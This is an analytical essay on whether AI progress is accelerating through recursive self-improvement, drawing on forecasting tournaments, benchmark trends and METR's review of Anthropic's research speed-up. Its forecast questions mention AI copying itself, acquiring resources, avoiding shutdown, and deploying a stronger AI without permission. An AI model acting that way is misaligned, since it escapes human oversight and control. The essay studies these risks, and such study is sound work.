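- The few tasks that AI still couldn't do might be important ones, as with self-driving cars.
- Physical skills would take longer than mental ones.
- AI might run out of useful training data.
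- People might build powerful AI and then not use it widely, because of its cost or because they decided against it. The median sceptic gave this about a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 4%.

These are mostly the same bottlenecks and adoption delays as in the earlier arguments about laboratories. But the 2450 date reflects more than the expected pace of AI progress. If AI did all the world's research within a decade and still obeyed people, humans would arguably remain the main force, so the event being forecast would not have happened. Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool or to stay under adequate control. A forecast more than four centuries ahead is also imprecise, and many participants said they had little confidence in their long-range answers.

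Forecasts about economic growth are better evidence. Participants estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. The median sceptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%. The two groups' ranges didn't overlap, since the highest estimate from a sceptic was 11.2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff, with average growth of about 19% a year, would easily meet this condition. The median sceptic therefore gave at most a 2% chance that even this slow takeoff would happen by 2070. Such sceptics disagree with Christiano about pace nearly as much as they do with Yudkowsky.

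Participants within each group disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and the other four didn't think it mattered. Some of the eight reasoned that an economy growing so fast would show that people had learned to control very capable AI.

The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of at least one of these in each period.

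| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The groups weren't far apart over the whole thousand years, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries. Although the sceptics expected slow change, several said they found their own numbers worryingly high.

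### Where each side started

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". One sceptic pointed out that people often predict the death of an old technology, only for it to persist because its users are attached to it. Another suggested that a substantially new technology would be widely available in 2030 only if it already had a consumer market in 2023. By that test, the sceptic thought virtual reality might be widely available by 2030 and humanoid robots wouldn't. The test makes sense for robots, which have to be manufactured, but less sense for software, which can reach millions of people within months.

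The concerned group said base rates were a poor guide because AI would change the world too radically for past cases to be much help. Yet they also started from a reference class, which was what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans got there. This is an outside view too, and the sceptics could fairly object that people build and train AI to be useful to them, which no mammal did with the first humans. Each side had a reference class that supported its own conclusion, which is the problem Yudkowsky complains about when he describes "reference class tennis".

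One concerned participant made the more modest point that if different reference classes give very different starting probabilities, nobody should start out extremely confident. That seems right to me, and it is a good argument against a forecast of 0.1%, though it does little to support one of 25%.

The two groups also used the rule about long chains in opposite directions. The sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If extinction needs four independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.8%. If survival needs four independent things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of extinction is 59%. Neither list looks unreasonable, but the first leaves out other ways to go extinct and the second leaves out other ways to survive. The choice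 of list can therefore matter more than any of the probabilities on it.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader defended the concerned group's long theoretical arguments. This reader said that people who expect a break from the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can just point to the record. Another reader accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has the harder case to make, and that one that fails to persuade a group of people with good forecasting records is probably no exception.

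I think this reply is strong against a detailed story of how AI kills everyone but weaker against the exception argument, which has only a few steps.

Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and one expected this to create a feedback loop. The sceptics mostly argued that the loop would start late, because AI still needs fundamental breakthroughs, and that its results would take a long time to reach the physical world. Rosenberg and colleagues did not record a claim that the loop would fade among the sceptics' main arguments about timing.

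### A hundredfold gain in a month

The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes* that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on a larger question. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. People spent about ten minutes on each question, and about an hour on each of four that the institute chose.

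One of the quick questions was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best result on the most common benchmark in some major area of AI would fall 100-fold within one month. This came close to a test of fast self-improvement. Rosenberg and colleagues thought such a drop very unlikely unless AI had found extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency, and both groups tended to treat it as a sign that AI could improve itself.

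The table shows this question, some others related to the pace of change, and the crux that would most reduce the disagreement. That crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The last two columns show each side's median forecast of catastrophe if the event happens. At the start of the study, the medians were 0.10% and 25%.

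| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold efficiency gain in a month | 2% | 15% | 0.30% | 32% |
| AI writes a better AI programmer and deploys it, both without permission | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 21% |
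| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |
| Testers find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% |
| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.50% | 26% |

The median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would triple after a 100-fold gain in a month, but only to 0.30%. Evidence that AI could avoid shutdown would raise it tenfold. This suggests that the sceptics' low forecasts don't depend mainly on doubting fast self-improvement, and that most of the disagreement about catastrophe would remain even if they expected AI research to accelerate enormously.

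The 100-fold question also sets a very high bar. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 100-fold gain normally takes about 4.2 years, so fitting it into one month would require progress at about 50 times the usual pace. Even if AI made research ten times as fast, which would be a very large change, efficiency would rise only about 2.5-fold in a month and the answer would still be "no".

Without further details, a "yes" wouldn't prove much about self-improvement either. A jump on one benchmark in one area of AI would be enough, and human researchers might find a trick that happened to work very well on it. A jump worth 4.2 years of earlier progress would also be too small for AI Impacts to count as a substantial discontinuity.

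The sceptics gave "no" a median chance of 98% and the concerned group 85%, so the answer by 2030 will probably be "no", which will be weak evidence for the sceptics. If we treat the two medians as rival views, a "no" multiplies the odds in favour of the sceptics by 98/85, or about 1.15. This would move a reader who gave both views equal credence to about 54% for the sceptics. A "yes" would multiply the odds in favour of the concerned group by 7.5 and move the same reader to about 88% for their view.

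Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering the question about METR, the best crux, would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that change would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if testers found nothing by 2030.

These "what if" forecasts aren't a firm basis for predicting how participants will change their minds, because one answer changed direction when people thought for longer. The institute asked twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The median concerned participant said 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% in the version that took about an hour, which is less than they gave without assuming any such deaths. Some participants may have given a lower figure because they expected a disaster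 to make governments act.

On some questions about what AI would be able to do, the sceptics' median forecasts were higher than the concerned group's. The sceptics' median was 70% on a question about AI coding, against 65%, and 20% on a question about solving new mathematical problems, against 10%. People who apply "things change slowly" to society can still expect a lot from software.

### The tournament's short-range forecasts

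All 11 sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, so its results allow a first check on their side's record. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its shorter-range questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall.

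The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Large language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

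In 2022, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. It happened in 2025, after three years rather than the roughly thirteen or eight they expected.

These errors count against the sceptics' rule as a way to predict AI's abilities. A forecaster who leans towards little change will tend to guess too low when something is changing quickly. The people with the best general forecasting records, including on politics and economics, were the furthest off. The modellers who kept underestimating the fall in solar costs made a similar mistake.

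But the four questions are less independent than they seem. The three benchmarks all measure language models, and the Olympiad systems built on the same progress, so a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all four wrong. The tournament also ended about a month before ChatGPT came out and companies began spending far more on this kind of AI. The overall results don't show how the 11 people who later joined the sceptics did individually, and they may have done better or worse than the average superforecaster.

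### Forecasts for 2025

People who made forecasts about 2025 did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | About right |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | About right |
| OSWorld | Using ordinary computer programs | Fairly close |
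| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | Fairly close |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 20 percentage points too low |

The reviewer read a few dozen forecasters' explanations and guessed at two reasons for the error on Cybench. Some forecasters had argued from how hard the benchmark looked rather than extending the existing trend. Many also overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability, a mistake they could make even if they were right about what AI could do.

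The RE-Bench result is the most relevant to self-improvement because its tasks resemble part of the work of building AI. If AI's ability to do that work had risen suddenly in 2025, the median forecast should have been too low. It wasn't, so there was no large surprise of this kind that year. But people who already expected a rapid rise would also have been right, and the test covered only one year.

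The forecasts for 2025 do not show that forecasters have learned how fast AI moves. They were made at most a year ahead, while some of the tournament's were made nearly three years ahead, and a slightly wrong growth rate causes a much smaller error over one year than over three. The two sets of forecasts also came from different people.

### What the errors can't show

Forecasts that keep turning out too low can make AI progress seem to be speeding up. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and a forecaster expects it to double every year, but it actually doubles every six months.

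| Years later | Forecast | Result | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |

The forecast falls further behind every year, even though the true growth rate never changes. To the forecaster, progress will seem to be speeding up. The tournament's errors are therefore good evidence against "slow", but they are compatible with steady growth. They can't show whether AI progress is accelerating, let alone whether AI's own research is the cause. More chips and more human researchers could also produce an acceleration.

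Asking the same forecasters again would help show whether the trend is accelerating. If they raise their expected growth rate once and are then accurate, they have probably corrected an old mistake about a steady trend, but if they have to raise it every year, they may be watching a real acceleration. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, presented in *Introducing LEAP*, could now produce this kind of evidence. A commenter on that post doubted that experts are accurate enough for their dates to be very informative, and was more interested in the panel's summaries of why experts disagree.

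Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side does better on them. On the evidence so far, I'd trust those forecasts only a little. Predicting benchmark scores takes a good sense of the trend, but the groups disagree about 2100 largely over what happens after AI becomes better than people at most mental work, and no forecaster has practice predicting that.

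### Fast forecasts that came too early

People who expect sudden change have made bad forecasts too, and for longer. In his 1965 paper describing the intelligence explosion, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Von Foerster's curve for world population reached infinity on a date he called "Doomsday", which is now about a month away. The population is a little over eight billion and growing more slowly than when he wrote.

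Good was wrong about when the process would start, so his error is almost no evidence of how fast it would go. Von Foerster fitted a curve to an acceleration that was already happening, and the acceleration later stopped. His error is the more worrying precedent for anyone who extends a curve of ever-shorter doubling times, because his curve had matched the past very well.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is easier to check than most fast forecasts because it gives dates. As of October 2026, its most important prediction, the automation of AI research, is not yet due. The scenario's earlier events are a fair test of its timing, but they provide only weak evidence about its claims on self-improvement, because an acceleration can look like a steady trend at first.

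If people are still doing most AI research at the end of 2027, the scenario's timeline will have been too early, as Good's was, but the loop it describes will remain untested. If AI instead took over the research on schedule and progress continued at its old pace, that would be much stronger evidence against the fast-takeoff view.

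## What measurements of AI progress show about acceleration

If AI progress is a steady exponential, the rule that trends continue still works, however fast the trend is. If recursive self-improvement is an exception to that rule, the growth rate should keep rising as AI does more of the research. Testing this requires evidence that progress is speeding up and separate evidence that AI's own work is the cause. A single speedup followed by a steady new pace isn't enough, because a new training method could have the same effect.

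### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The closest thing to a general measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to this index, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same. A laboratory that doubles either one at regular intervals therefore gains points at a constant rate, which appears as a straight line on a graph. A self-improvement loop that shortened those intervals would bend the line upwards.

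Progress has clearly sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI later found that the best score has risen linearly since then, at 14 points a year, while models without reasoning gained only 6.

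Ordinary growth in the inputs can explain the trend from late 2024 without a strengthening self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Together, these increase effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year, which should add about 16 to 18 points. The actual gain was slightly smaller.

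The newest score is harder to interpret. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. At 14 points a year, the trend from GPT-5 would have reached about 167 or 168 by then, so the new model is roughly half a year ahead. But this is only one model, and existing scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI refits the index. The 90% interval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is five points wide, or about four months of progress.

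### METR's time horizons

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR measures it mainly with software tasks, because they have clear criteria for success. The longest horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours by April 2026.

Estimates of the doubling time agree that progress got faster but not on how much, and they depend on the period measured. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives about seven months for the early years and about three months since 2024. Globaia's chart shows 129 days from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI finds a speed-up of 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months.

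It's also possible that the faster pace was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculates what would happen if growth then returned to its old rate. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years at the old rate. That is roughly two extra years of ordinary progress, and AI would keep that gain after growth slowed.

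The longest time horizons can't settle whether progress is accelerating, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January 2026 update has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few remain to show where it starts to fail, and a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter, so it stays within the range of the tasks for longer.

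Even at a steady doubling rate, the time horizon would grow substantially by mid-2028. From 17 hours in April 2026, doubling every 129 days would bring it to about 1,400 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about six weeks. Chan and colleagues similarly say that tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. This forecast extends the recent trend without assuming that growth speeds up.

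### Other reasons for a faster trend

AI research done by AI can't explain much of the change in 2024, because as late as January 2025, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved. Reasoning models are a more likely cause, since they arrived at about the right time and labs were putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

This kind of training works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in several, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Most benchmarks that cover enough years to show acceleration test programming or mathematics, so most of the long-term data comes from areas where this training helps most.

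More computing power could also speed up the trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during the surge of 2023. The total supply of new chips therefore doesn't look like the cause of a lasting acceleration. A single laboratory could still make a sudden advance by putting an unusually large share of its chips into one training run.

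People sometimes also cite revenue as evidence of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from early 2026, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's rising share of the total would increase the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster than before.

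Total revenue can grow at an accelerating rate even if each company's growth rate stays constant. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

### How much of the research AI does

By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, and each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so this increase doesn't show that research sped up by the same amount.

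Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what the eightfold figure implies about research speed. If the rest of an engineer's work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. A commenter on his post said output could at most double if coding used to take half the engineer's time. By the same reasoning, output could rise eightfold only if everything other than coding used to take an eighth of the time or less.

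That seems too low for research engineers. More likely, they now write a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before, such as quick tests of doubtful ideas. These tests have some value, but less per line than the code people used to write by hand. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

Anthropic's index of research automation is more informative because it covers more than code. The company divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Each month it rates how much of each task its model Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result. Globaia lists the share of work that Claude led in 2026:

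| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

In August, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

The share of tasks that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, but AI's contribution to progress didn't necessarily grow 26-fold. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating to leading, so a modest improvement can shift many tasks at once. The tasks that people still lead may also matter most. Epoch AI made a similar list of 62 tasks and judged that AI only helps people think when they choose what to work on, allocate computing power or decide what to release.

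Claude also produced the ratings. When Anthropic compared them with its staff's judgments, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. So Claude doesn't seem to be an especially unreliable judge, but the low agreement between people suggests that the levels are hard to tell apart.

Evidence on the quality of AI's research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. AI also tends to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. But it often fails at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

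Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. The four autonomous attempts in Trehan and Chopra (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, showed weaknesses in both judgement and execution. These examples are too few to establish a success rate, but the weaknesses show why figures about code can overstate how much research AI can do.

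### Asking the researchers

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them have risen quickly:

| Estimate | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Technical workers in METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 4 |
| Anthropic staff using the newest internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall progress, October 2026 | about 2 |

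The first three rows are people's guesses about their own productivity, while the last compares the company's progress with its earlier pace. Someone can honestly report a twelvefold gain even if the company as a whole gains far less. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the overall pace only doubles:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

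### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR interview its staff and see internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

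The main evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are still consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out.

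METR says it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration comes largely from people using AI as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

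If training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, software improvements must have sped up far more than twofold. Compute growth of four- to fivefold a year adds about 10 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. That leaves about 5 points a year from software before October 2025 and about 19 since, nearly four times as much. This calculation is rough because Anthropic's version of the index may respond to compute differently. A change that large in about a year is concerning, but it is also a reason to look for other explanations.

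The speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models to the trend. Anthropic may have been behind the leaders in 2025, in which case part of its rapid progress was catching up. But the lower figure could be misleading, because other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

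Anthropic had previously reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's central estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this. The AI Futures Project calculates that if progress has doubled and AI is responsible for about 80% of the gain, AI alone has sped it up about 1.7 times. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

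Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

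### A one-time jump or a loop

METR's result is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, but it doesn't show that this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. According to Globaia, three writers at Scheme point out that a one-time jump in the pace fits the data as well as a feedback loop does.

Steady and accelerating progress are hard to distinguish after only a year. An index of AI progress that rises at a constant 29 points a year gains as much in that year as one that rises at an annual rate of 20 points for six months and then 38 points for the next six.

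| Months since the change | Constant faster pace | Rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 points | 10 points |
| 12 | 29 points | 29 points |
| 18, if the pace rises in the same proportion again | 43.5 points | about 65 points |

Both cases end the year with the same gain. Before then, they are never more than 4.5 points apart, which is less than the width of the interval on o1-mini's score. Six months later the difference is more than 20 points, so scores from 2027 should be much more useful for telling the cases apart than any further analysis of the 2026 scores.

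If the new pace holds, the AI Futures Project expects 2027 to bring progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace. If each gain speeds up the next, it expects four to five years' worth. Scheme also considers that one larger training run may have caused much of the jump and that the real speed-up may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

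### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues had tried to measure the loop directly in September 2026. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They take the return to research to be about 1. They measure capability in index points, so the last term is about 6.5, the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*. The response of research effort must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

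For the actual figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, the average gain is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, which is below the threshold of one.

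A loop of this strength can still speed up progress a lot. With a return of 1, a 1% increase in human research effort would raise efficiency by 1% without the loop. But more efficient algorithms make AI better at research, which adds another 0.56%, and this in turn adds about 0.31%. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. AI could therefore roughly double the pace of progress, as METR thinks it may have done at Anthropic, even if the loop can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

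All three inputs are doubtful. The return to research is the easiest to vary, because published estimates of it differ so widely:

| Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% | No |
| 0.8 | 19% | No |
| 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 1.2 | 13% | No |
| 1.9 | 8% | Yes |
| 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

The conclusion "below the threshold" is weak because some published estimates would reverse it. The value of 1 also assumes that research effort triples each year. The share of its computing power that OpenAI spends on internal coding has risen 100-fold, which suggests that AI labour is now making effort grow much faster than that. If so, an estimate that assumes tripling is too high.

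The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Applying it to algorithms assumes that doubling their efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. The evidence that new algorithms help large models more than small ones casts doubt on this, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might gain fewer points than calculated. If the figure were 5, the threshold would rise to 20%.

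The 9% figure is the weakest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on experiments. If the real gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect of the latest point may be larger. If productivity rose only 1.3-fold over the first ten points and reached fourfold by the sixteenth, the gain over the last six would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

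Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. The later Slack polls don't clearly confirm this, because the index rose very fast along with the productivity estimates. The staff's estimates doubled in the few months between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If that took four months, the index rose by about 10 points at the pace METR found, so the estimates rose about 7% per point.

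Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that less than doubling its strength would be enough. On their formula, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, instead of four times.

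That figure is believable for whole research projects, as opposed to individual engineers' tasks, so Naam's claim isn't obviously too low. METR's later assessment counts somewhat against it, since a gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times is unlikely to account for most of a twofold speed-up. But the assessment isn't entirely independent of the earlier calibration, because Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill worked on both.

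### From partial to full automation

The paper by Chan and colleagues has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but write that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

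One estimate is that after full automation, OpenAI alone could run 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. This is based on the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) OpenAI can generate a day and the number of tokens AI has used on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems.

Chan and colleagues then use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, where the central values for the return range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages for the two terms in Jones's equation are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or about 76%, as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take

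4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones's λ allows for duplicated effort, so it should be at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping the same return would stretch the 17 months to about 23. The return is also uncertain, since its 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the three areas. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made software research look more productive than it would be on a fixed stock of chips.

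The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train a model. Training runs can take three months or more, but the third doubling in the calculation takes less than that. If progress continued at ten times today's pace and each run took three months, each run would have to improve software quality about a hundredfold. Developers might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train new ones faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.
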